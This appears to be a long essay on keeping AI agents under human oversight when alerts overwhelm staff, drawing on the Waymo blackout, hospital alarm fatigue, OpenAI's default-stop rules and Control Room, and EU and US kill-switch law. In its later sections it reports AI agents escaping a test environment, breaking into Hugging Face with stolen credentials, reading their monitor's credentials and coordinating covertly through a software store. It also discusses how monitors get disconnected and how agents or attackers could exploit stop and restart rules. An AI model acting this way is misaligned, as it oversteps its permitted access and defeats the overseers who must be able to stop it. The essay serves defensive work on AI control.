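A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

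Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that its choice is safe. Remote "fleet response" staff answer these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

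At least three Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge had also slowed its answers on its hotline for emergency workers.

Although the staff were at work, no one was available to help the cars at the back of the queue. A company that plans for an average day assumes that its cars will run into difficulty at different times, but a blackout causes trouble for many of them at once. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total, and 60 requests arrive every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. In this invented example, a team that copes easily with 35 requests a minute fails within half an hour at 60.

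Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly fair, although the software determined how often the cars requested help. Future Transport-News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* reports that Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests earlier in its deployment. Staff can handle frequent requests from a small fleet, but a company that adds cars or agents needs to check whether its staff can still answer them all.

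Some of the taxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, pointed out that staff clearing such a jam might have to move particular cars first, which is hard if they treat every car as a separate case. Overseers of AI agents could have the same difficulty if a failed database caused 40 agents to raise an alert each. They would need to see the alerts grouped as a single problem affecting all 40 agents.

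Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Within days it announced a software update that would give the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts. If the update works, the cars should need less help in the next blackout, but people will also check fewer of their decisions. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

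The hotline is the easiest part of this story for other operators to learn from. A firefighter who wants a car moved shouldn't have to wait behind requests from the cars. A company with AI agents should likewise keep a separate line, with its own staff, for people who want to stop an agent.

### Sending fewer alerts

The most direct remedy is to send fewer alerts, which some hospitals have done. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes an intensive-care unit that changed its monitors' settings and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell from 88 to 59 per patient per day, but the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the changes felt much the same about the alarms, perhaps because 59 was still too many. In another study, cited in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*,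 a hospital adjusted its limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% and had 43% fewer needless alarms, without compromising patients' safety. Neither study randomly assigned units to the new settings, so other changes may have contributed to the reductions.

Another approach is to deal with the noisiest sources first. In a randomised trial at a children's hospital, staff on four units met to discuss the patients whose monitors sounded most often. Afterwards, these patients had 97 fewer alarms a day than patients who weren't discussed. Some of that drop may be chance, since a patient picked for an unusually noisy day will often have a quieter one next. The alarm rate for whole units hardly changed, because staff discussed less than one patient per unit per day.

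Removing minor warnings may also make people take the rest more seriously. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors accepted 40% of the remaining drug-interaction warnings in primary-care practices that had screened out many unimportant ones. That is a far higher share than in most hospitals, though the practices may have differed from hospitals in other ways.

A company that cuts back on alerts risks switching off one it will need. It can reduce this risk by removing the agent's ability to do harm before removing the alert. In Anthropic's internal use, confining Claude Code to a sandbox with limited access to files and the internet cut its permission requests by 84%. If an agent can't reach the customer database, an overseer doesn't need to approve every command to prevent deletions there.

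Companies also tend to add alerts more readily than they remove them. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* acknowledged that they had too many alerts, but their review process changed or retired few. The hospital's administrators counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed, whether or not it helped anyone. An operator could give each alert an end date and remove it then unless someone can point to a time when it was useful.

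### Ranking and batching

People already respond to some alarms faster than others. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that nurses at a children's hospital took more than ten minutes on average to respond, and that under 1% of alarms needed action. But HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the same nurses took 1.2 minutes when an alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Overseers can do the same if the screen shows which agents might be doing something irreversible.

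A company could divide its 101 daily alerts like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the agent may be doing | Alerts per day | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Something irreversible | 5 | Software pauses the agent; an overseer checks it at once |
| Damage that the company can repair within a day | 26 | An overseer checks a batch every hour |
| Something unusual but harmless so far | 70 | An engineer reviews them each morning, grouped by cause |

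The overseer now has five urgent interruptions a day instead of 101. However, a serious problem may first appear as something unusual but harmless. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a software store as a message board, which did no damage on its own. A monitor that ranked alerts only by immediate harm would have put this near the bottom.

A low-ranked alert may also get no attention. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to reminders that interrupted their work than to those that didn't. If the company doesn't set aside anyone's time for the morning review, it has in effect switched off 70 alerts a day.

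Checking alerts in batches saves time because ten alerts with the same cause take little longer to check together than one. It is safe only if the time between batches, plus the time to check the alerts and stop the agent, is shorter than the time before the damage becomes irreversible. Hourly batches would be too slow for an agent that can do irreversible damage in 30 minutes.

### Rotation, and a limit on the backlog

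Overseers slow down as the day goes on. HealthExec reports that nurses' response times increased by 15% with every hour of their shift. At that rate, a response that took five minutes at the start of an eight-hour shift would take about 15 by the end. A company could rotate its overseers to other work every two hours, but it would need more trained people, and information may be lost at each handover. An overseer who has watched an agent all morning may connect three odd events that three people, each seeing only one, would dismiss.

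None of these measures prevents a surge like Waymo's, so the company also needs to limit the backlog. It might decide that no urgent alert should wait more than five minutes and no overseer should have more than ten unchecked. When the backlog reaches either limit, software calls in more people or pauses some agents.

Extra people help if they can start before the harm window closes. A colleague at the next desk probably can, but someone at home may take half an hour to begin, and the backlog will have grown by then. The company should therefore set the limit well below the point where its overseers fail. It should also expect a failure affecting all its agents to keep the second team busy too.

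Pausing agents works faster and may be cheaper than expected. If a needless stop costs $500 and a missed one costs $500,000, as assumed earlier, pausing all 100 falsely flagged sessions would cost $50,000 a day, a tenth of the cost of missing the dangerous one. But someone must then decide whether each paused agent may restart. If only the operations manager can do that, the manager will receive 101 requests and may start approving them as quickly as the overseers dismissed alerts. The company could let engineers restart agents that can't do anything irreversible and leave only the others to the manager.

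Attackers could also abuse the limit by triggering enough false alerts to shut down a company's agents. A shutdown would be better than an exhausted reviewer approving a malicious action, but it could still be expensive. A pause also has to leave each agent in a safe state. Waymo's cars cautiously stopped when they were unsure, but some stopped in front of emergency vehicles. An operator whose agents do urgent work should first pause those with less urgent tasks, so its overseers can watch the agents that have to keep running.

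## What should happen when nobody answers

By 2:25 a.m. the hospital has paged all four people in its line of succession, and none of them has made a decision. Its agent is still sending urgent test results to the wrong doctors. Someone should have decided weeks earlier what the agent does in this situation, because without that decision it carries on.

A default stop automatically halts an AI system when no person answers a page within a set time. The system should stop because the company can no longer count on a person to make a judgement in time to prevent harm. An unanswered page is itself only weak evidence of danger, since people sleep through false alerts as easily as true ones. The exception is when an intruder or the AI system itself has blocked the page.

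### Four possible defaults

| Default | Cost if the alert was false | Risk if the alert was true | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | None | The damage goes on until someone wakes up | An agent that only reads approved data and drafts reports |
| Continue with fewer permissions | The work that needed the missing permissions | The agent misuses a permission it still has | An agent that people depend on all night |
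| Pause | Delay until someone looks | Commands already sent and helper agents keep running | An agent whose work can wait, such as the one tidying the database |
| Terminate | Delay, lost progress and the effort of starting again | Half-finished work stays half-finished, and responders may lose evidence in the agent's memory | A test that the company can easily repeat |

A company can use several of these in sequence. The database agent could lose its permission to delete as soon as the alert goes out, pause after ten minutes without a decision, and shut down if nobody has looked at it by morning. Removing one permission causes very little disruption, and it stops the deletions, which gives anyone who responds to the alert more time to think.

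The harm window determines how long the software can wait for a person:

longest wait after the page = harm window − detection − notification − execution

In the database job, the harm window is 30 minutes, detection takes five and notification one. If software can stop the job in one minute, people have 23 minutes to answer and decide. They would have only 19 if someone had to stop it by hand, which takes five. The company should set the time-out well below 23 minutes, since any of these estimates may be wrong.

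The hospital has no spare time. The laboratory needs the last five minutes to start telephoning, so the software has to order the full stop at 2:25 and call the laboratory at the same time. If it stops the agent without telling anyone, urgent results won't reach any doctors.

### Trains, rockets and light aircraft

Engineers have long built machines that act when a person fails to. The vigilance device on a train, which American railways call an alerter, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. US rules set the interval between checks, in seconds, at roughly 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, except at low speeds. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph, and in both cases the train travels two-thirds of a mile between checks.

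The regulators in effect limited how far a train can travel without a sign of life from its driver. An operator could similarly limit how much an agent can destroy while nobody answers. An operator willing to risk 10,000 records could wait 100 minutes for an answer if the agent deletes 100 records a minute, but only five minutes if it deletes 2,000 a minute.

A drowsy driver can learn to press the reset button almost without waking, much as the firefighter acknowledged his pager and went back to sleep. Many alerters therefore also reset when the driver uses the controls, such as the throttle. This is better evidence that the driver is alert, and it avoids interrupting a busy driver. The equivalent for an agent's overseer is a recorded decision about the alert.

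A stopped train is usually safe, but a rocket can't stop in flight. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches the rocket's course and sends a radio command to destroy it if it strays towards people. Newer rockets carry computers that compare the rocket's position with limits set before launch and trigger the destruction themselves. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

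In May 2017, safety officials ended Rocket Lab's first test flight from New Zealand about four minutes after launch because ground equipment had stopped receiving proper tracking data. The rocket was healthy, but a contractor had set up the equipment wrongly. People gave the order, but the rule they followed uses the same logic as a default stop. I would still call the rule a good one if the alternative was an untracked rocket, though the accident is a reason to check the tracking equipment as carefully as the rocket.

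Even a correct command to stop can take effect late. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control on its first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosive charges, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 seconds more before it broke up. An operator testing an automatic stop should keep timing until the damage ends, rather than stop timing when the software issues the command.

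An aircraft with people on board needs a default that keeps it flying. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects no response from the pilot. It selects an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands, and shuts down the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and transmitted a synthetic-voice message to air traffic controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. The plane landed safely near Denver. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had been conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They had left the system in control because they were over mountains in icing conditions and didn't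 know why the pressure had failed, and they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

The system therefore wrongly treated the pilots as absent, but this did no harm because they could overrule it and landing was sensible anyway. The company also said that the pilots had to accept all of the system's help or none of it. This is an argument for letting overseers who arrive late adjust a default action as well as cancel it.

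### How likely the danger has to be

An automatic stop needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss that a stop would prevent. Then:

expected cost of stopping = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of continuing = p × L

Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a needless stop costs $50,000 and a necessary one prevents a $5 million loss, the threshold is 50,000 ÷ 5,050,000, or about 1%. An engineer who is 95% sure that an alert is false should therefore still stop the agent. The monitor that raised 100 false alerts for every true one is exactly at this threshold, because 100 needless stops at $50,000 each cost as much as the one loss they prevent.

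A short pause lowers C. If pausing the agent for half an hour costs $500, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000. The company could pause the agent at that probability and terminate it only at 1%. This assumes the pause prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, because helper agents kept running, the threshold would double to 0.02%, which is still very low.

A pause can last for hours if nobody is there to end it. At $1,000 an hour, a pause from 3 a.m. until staff arrive at 9 costs $6,000, which raises the threshold to 0.12%. The company should use this threshold for its default stop, since the software will trigger that stop only when people aren't answering.

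The weakest number in the calculation is usually L.

| Estimate of L | Threshold for a stop costing $50,000 | Threshold for a pause costing $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| $50 million | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Suppose 1% of alerts are true. The $50,000 stop is a mistake if L is $500,000 and clearly right if L is $50 million, so the company has to know L to within about a factor of ten, and it may have no idea. The $500 pause is worth ordering in every row. This seems to me the best argument for making pauses cheap, because people who strongly disagree about how dangerous an agent is can still agree to pause it.

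People tend to underestimate L when it matters most. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had reason to think that the worst outcome was a spoiled test, because the agents were supposed to be in a closed environment. An estimate based on what an agent is meant to reach will be far too low once the agent has got out. Outsiders can't make a better estimate without the company's help. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. He complained in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

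The formula has other limits. A monitor's score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of danger. The company can learn the actual chance only by checking how often past alerts with that score were correct, and it will have few serious cases to count. The formula also treats a $5 million loss as 100 times worse than a $50,000 one, but if the larger loss would bankrupt a small company, that company should stop sooner than the formula indicates. A company may also leave out losses that fall on others, as they did on Hugging Face.

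### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Before the break-in, OpenAI had published no default of this kind. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, the company promised to triage, investigate and escalate safety incidents "as appropriate", with no time limit and no rule for an unanswered alert. Its technical report in August was much more specific. According to OpenAI, the rules were as follows:

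- Software that reads the models' reasoning and actions notifies security and research staff. The goal is to send the notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page people around the clock. The people paged may end the experiments concerned.
- If the safety, security and research teams are paged and can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
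- OpenAI was still working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations if the people paged do not respond "within a short period of time".

Under the third rule, responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule might also have helped on 19 July. Even if the page had taken the full 30 minutes to go out and the responders had used their full 30 minutes, a pause would have come an hour after the first alert, 100 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. But the responders would have had to know what to pause, and they had not yet traced the alert to the test.

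The wording also leaves room for error. A responder who attributed the 27 June alert to the nature of the test might have called it a false positive, although it was accurate, and let the test continue. OpenAI could fix this by requiring a pause whenever agents have crossed a boundary, whatever responders think the reason was.

OpenAI also promised to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. Its triggers would include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The protocol would state which teams must take part and who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. Deciding who approves restoration matters after the premature restart in July. In August the protocol was still only planned, and the report did not specify which posts would hold each power.

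OpenAI told two members of Congress in a letter that its engineers were still developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar dates the letter to 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that shutdown still depended on people at that point, and that the end goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

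By November OpenAI had built much of it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from a Chinese news site, explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training or under test. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
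2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The 35 seconds come from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that takes time to update. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. At the average pace of the Hugging Face break-in, one action every 22 seconds, agents could take one more step in 35 seconds, perhaps two. That would have been fast enough for most of the break-in, but too slow to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Control Room also cuts off only the model's next output, so commands already sent and accounts already created remain.

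If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research and is expanding to other research, while the models OpenAI sells have separate arrangements. A company running a database agent on one of those models still has to build its own default stop.

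OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these measures together on 18 November. One of them is an automatic stop that doesn't wait for an answer. Training takes place without internet access, and the work stops if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Such a rule, if it had worked, would have ended the tests on 8 July, two days before agents had any Hugging Face credentials.

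It is less clear whether OpenAI has finished the mechanism it described in August, in which an unanswered page leads to termination. The mechanism matters less than it did, because when a monitor pauses a job directly, the job has already stopped by the time anyone is paged. It still matters for alerts serious enough to page someone but not to pause the job.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

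Anthropic has put more emphasis on finding out whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When they detect something, the company's system can flag the behaviour, hold up a risky action and alert a person. Holding up a single action is a narrow default stop that causes little disruption, since the agent's other work can go on. If nobody responds, the outcome depends on how long the action is held and whether it eventually goes ahead.

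In September 2025, Google DeepMind added to its Frontier Safety Framework the risk that a model might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. That version of the framework set no deadline for answering an alert and no default action if nobody answers.

OpenAI therefore seems to be the only one of the three companies to have published a time limit. Its practice may not be the safest, because either of the others may have a stricter unpublished rule, and OpenAI wrote its own only after a serious failure. But when a rule is published, employees and outsiders can ask whether the company followed it.

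### When an automatic stop does harm

Anyone who can trigger a default stop can use it to do harm. An attacker might set off alerts about a competitor's agents at night and block the pages to its staff, so that nobody answers and the software shuts the agents down. A system that fails closed is an even better target. Whoever disables Control Room, for example, halts all the research that depends on it. OpenAI can tolerate that because its research can wait, but a hospital couldn't tolerate a similar interruption to its work.

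Operators can limit the damage a stop causes by making it narrow. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that Axios says can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. If an alert about one agent stops only that agent, an attacker who wants to stop 200 agents has to trigger 200 alerts, and a burst that large would suggest an attack.

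An attacker may keep causing needless stops in the hope that someone will switch off the default of stopping. After three in a week, a tired engineer will be tempted to do so. Switching it off should therefore need the same approval as restarting a stopped agent, and nobody should be able to do it alone, even in the middle of the night.

A more serious worry is that the stop itself will hurt someone. For some systems, C is as large as L. If a needless stop at a hospital with no fallback could do $2 million of harm, and so could a missed one, the threshold is 50%, and the software shouldn't stop the agent on a weak suspicion. The formula favours stopping only when a needless stop would do little harm. The hospital limits that harm by keeping laboratory staff ready to telephone results. Without them, it would need a milder default and someone awake all night.

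People may also answer fewer pages once they know that the software will act for them. A half-asleep responder can reason that the agent will stop in ten minutes anyway. The company may tolerate this if each stop costs $500, but not if it costs $50,000. It can treat every default stop as a paging failure, even when the stop was right, and find out the next day why nobody answered.

Monitors also miss danger, and a default stop doesn't help if no alert goes out. This is one reason to keep leases as well.

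### An AI monitor with the power to stop

OpenAI's monitoring models can pause a job without asking anyone, so they already have a form of stop authority. This raises the question of who supervises them, since a second AI model assigned to watch them would need supervision too.

I think this objection is weaker than it first appears. A monitor that can only stop agents does limited harm when it stops too many, because people soon notice that their work isn't finished in the morning. It does more harm when it misses a dangerous agent, because nobody notices a missing alert. But a monitor that could only page people would miss dangerous agents just as often. The danger comes from relying on the monitor at all, and giving it the power to stop agents adds little.

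The monitor's power to stop other systems needs limits, because an attacker who took control of it could shut down other monitors or the software that defends the company's network. The monitor should need a person's approval to stop either of these. It should also have its own credentials, stored where the agents it watches can't read them. On 19 July, the credentials of OpenAI's monitoring tool were stored where the agents it watched could read them.

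The operator also has to decide what happens when the monitor stops responding. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and wrote in September that the company had neither confirmed nor denied them. If an agent can run only while a working monitor is connected, disconnecting the monitor stops the agent. Someone who wants to run a test without a monitor would then have to change the rule openly, which leaves a record.

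The countdown after an unanswered page should run on a simple timer with no AI in it. The timer doesn't need to understand what the agent is doing, and the agent can't extend the countdown by arguing for more time. A timer can malfunction, but unlike a language model, it can be checked completely by an engineer in an afternoon.

### A machine may stop an agent but not restart it

The same formula explains why software shouldn't have restart authority. An agent should stay stopped as long as the probability of danger is above C ÷ (C + L), where C is now the cost of keeping it stopped until somebody can check. If the wait lasts an hour and costs $1,000, and L is still $5 million, the threshold is 0.02%, so whoever restarts the agent has to be at least 99.98% sure that it is safe.

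The monitor that raised the alert can't reach that level of confidence by running its check again, because it will probably repeat any mistake it made the first time. The missing evidence usually has to come from outside the monitor. The duty manager at the hospital knew that a colleague had loaded invented patients for a training session, which he couldn't have learned from the agent's logs.

The one reasonable exception is for jobs that stopped only because Control Room failed. If the software refuses every request during a ten-minute failure, it stops hundreds of jobs that nobody suspects of anything. Asking a person to approve each one would waste attention, so they can resume when Control Room returns, provided someone has confirmed that no agent caused the failure. Jobs that a monitor or a person had already stopped must stay stopped, because otherwise an agent could free itself by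 crashing the system that was holding it.

While everyone sleeps, software can still do most of the preparation. It can collect the logs, list the accounts and helper agents that the stopped agent created, and test possible repairs on a copy of the data, so that the operations manager has the results in the morning.

A restart can also be gradual. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. When it announced this in August, it was keeping its largest planned run on hold and training on a smaller scale first to gather evidence about how the models behaved. The company with the database agent could similarly have it tidy 100 records under supervision before letting it run unsupervised overnight again.

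## When the operator does not act: hosts, regulators and the law

Suppose the company with the database agent never built an automatic stop, everyone on its rota is away for a holiday weekend, and the agent is deleting records. Only someone outside the company could then stop it.

### Who else can cut off an agent

An AI agent needs a model, a computer, a network, electricity and chips, and a different business may control each. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls these "intervention levels". It adds that the "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch, may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

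This table applies their idea to the database agent. The last column describes what an operator can reasonably expect of large businesses, but a small host may have nobody on duty.

| Level | What its owner can cut off | What else goes down | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | One access key, or the company's whole account | With the account, every agent the company runs on that provider's models | Engineers on call, though a stranger may reach only a web form |
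| Cloud host | The agent's machine, or the whole account | With the account, the company's website and perhaps the database itself | Staff on duty, but quick telephone support may cost extra |
| Network operator | Traffic to and from one address, or many | Everything else at those addresses, including the engineers' own remote access | An operations centre, used mainly to dealing with customers and other networks |
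| Data centre | Power or connections to one machine, or the building | Other customers' work | Technicians on site, who take instructions from tenants |
| Chip | A single processor, or a group of them | Every other job on those processors | The data centre's technicians; a remote switch would need something like the proposed chip licences |

Other options fall between acting on one chip and acting on a whole building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limiting the connections between chips and using software to classify the work a data centre is doing.

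A narrow stop does less collateral damage, but whoever orders it has to know more. Suppose an agent is damaging a supplier's systems, and the supplier can identify the cloud host from the internet address sending the commands. Only the host knows which customer is using that address, and only the model provider knows which of that customer's keys belongs to the agent. The supplier will therefore usually find a broad way to stop the agent before it finds a narrow one.

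Sometimes there is no separate provider to call. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so a complaint to the provider would have gone to the same company that hadn't yet recognised the agents as its own. If an operator has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't withdraw it.

The company could make some of these calls unnecessary by authorizing an outsider in advance to stop the agent. For example, its cloud host might agree to disconnect only the agent's machine if a caller reports damage and none of three named people answers within ten minutes. The host would need to check for signs of damage first, because otherwise a competitor could get the agent shut down with a false report. A large host may refuse to make special arrangements for a small customer, in which case the company could give an outside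 security firm a login that can only revoke the agent's credentials.

### What an affected outsider can do

A business under attack by an agent can only block the agent's access to the business's own systems. Hugging Face could do that, but it couldn't stop the agents at OpenAI, where agents from the same test were still working six days later.

Blocking the agent is still the quickest protection, because the victim needs nobody's permission. The victim can cancel the credentials the agent is using, block traffic from its address or take a server offline. It may have to do all three, since an agent with 14 stolen credentials can log in again with a different one.

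Operators could make themselves easier to find by having their agents include the on-call person's phone number in requests to other companies. Those companies could then call someone who knows how to stop the agent. An agent that has broken out of a test could leave the number out, but one that is mistaken about its job probably wouldn't.

### Europe requires a stop button

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both the stop mechanism and the person who operates it, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

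Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That would help the night-shift engineers who have passwords but no permission. The article doesn't require anyone to be on duty at 3 a.m., or specify who takes over when the overseer is ill. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes a deputy, though this isn't explicit in the text.

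Under Article 26, an organisation that identifies a serious incident must inform the system's provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duty to report to the authorities. This reporting duty does not require anyone to stop the system on the absent provider's behalf.

Neither article's duties apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the rules won't cover many agents. The hospital's agent might well count as high-risk, but one that tidies a customer database probably wouldn't.

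The European Commission has its own powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, and has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

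The Commission's power under Article 93 is suited to action over weeks or months, so an operator whose agent is out of control shouldn't expect the Commission to intervene overnight. Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making any request. Article 93 sets no deadline in hours and designates no on-call official.

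### A trading rule that requires someone to answer

European financial regulation deals with the absence of overseers much more directly. Since January 2018, investment firms that trade by algorithm have had to follow Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a set of technical standards usually called RTS 6. Each firm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses.

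The firm's compliance staff must always be able to contact the people who can use that function, or have direct access to it themselves. Regulators and trading venues must also be able to reach the staff who monitor the trading. The firm must periodically test its communication channels, including its procedures outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in time. Its monitoring software must raise alerts within five seconds.

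A companion regulation also gives the trading venue a kill function. The venue can cancel a firm's orders at the firm's request when the firm is technically unable to cancel them itself, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended the firm. So if the firm's own system fails, an outside party that is already operating can see the orders and has a legal right to cancel them.

RTS 6 requires a firm to make its people reachable, which Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't. But it doesn't set out a line of succession, so a firm could comply on paper with a contact list of people who are all on the same plane and can't be reached. Cancelling orders also doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through.

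AI regulators could copy the contact rules almost word for word. The exchange's switch would be harder to copy, because every order on an exchange passes through it, while an AI agent can act through hundreds of unrelated services. Cloud hosts and model providers come closest to the exchange's position, but neither sees everything an agent does.

### The American bills

The most detailed proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require the companies it covers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

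The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of incident count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
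- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is extremely broad and, read literally, could cover a coding agent that cheats on a routine task. But the bill applies only to systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models either.

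The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and that a commercial model also took part. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the bill didn't cover the incident most often cited in support of it.

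The bill names no stand-in for an official who can't be reached. Federal law provides for acting officials when a post is vacant or its holder is too ill to serve, but not when the holder is asleep or on a plane. Requiring consultation makes the problem worse. Suppose each of the four officials has a 90% chance of answering within an hour at night, independently of the others. The chance that all four answer is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any one of them could order a temporary stop, only one would have to answer, and the chance of that is 99.99%.

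A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't decide within five days, the bill treats the request as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill therefore keeps a system stopped if the secretary doesn't answer the request, but it has no default for stopping a system when the secretary hasn't issued an order.

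Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the government might learn of one only after the damage was done. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. But no provision would require a company to have someone available at night to receive the order.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its supporters would have to introduce it again. His prospects may improve then, since House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

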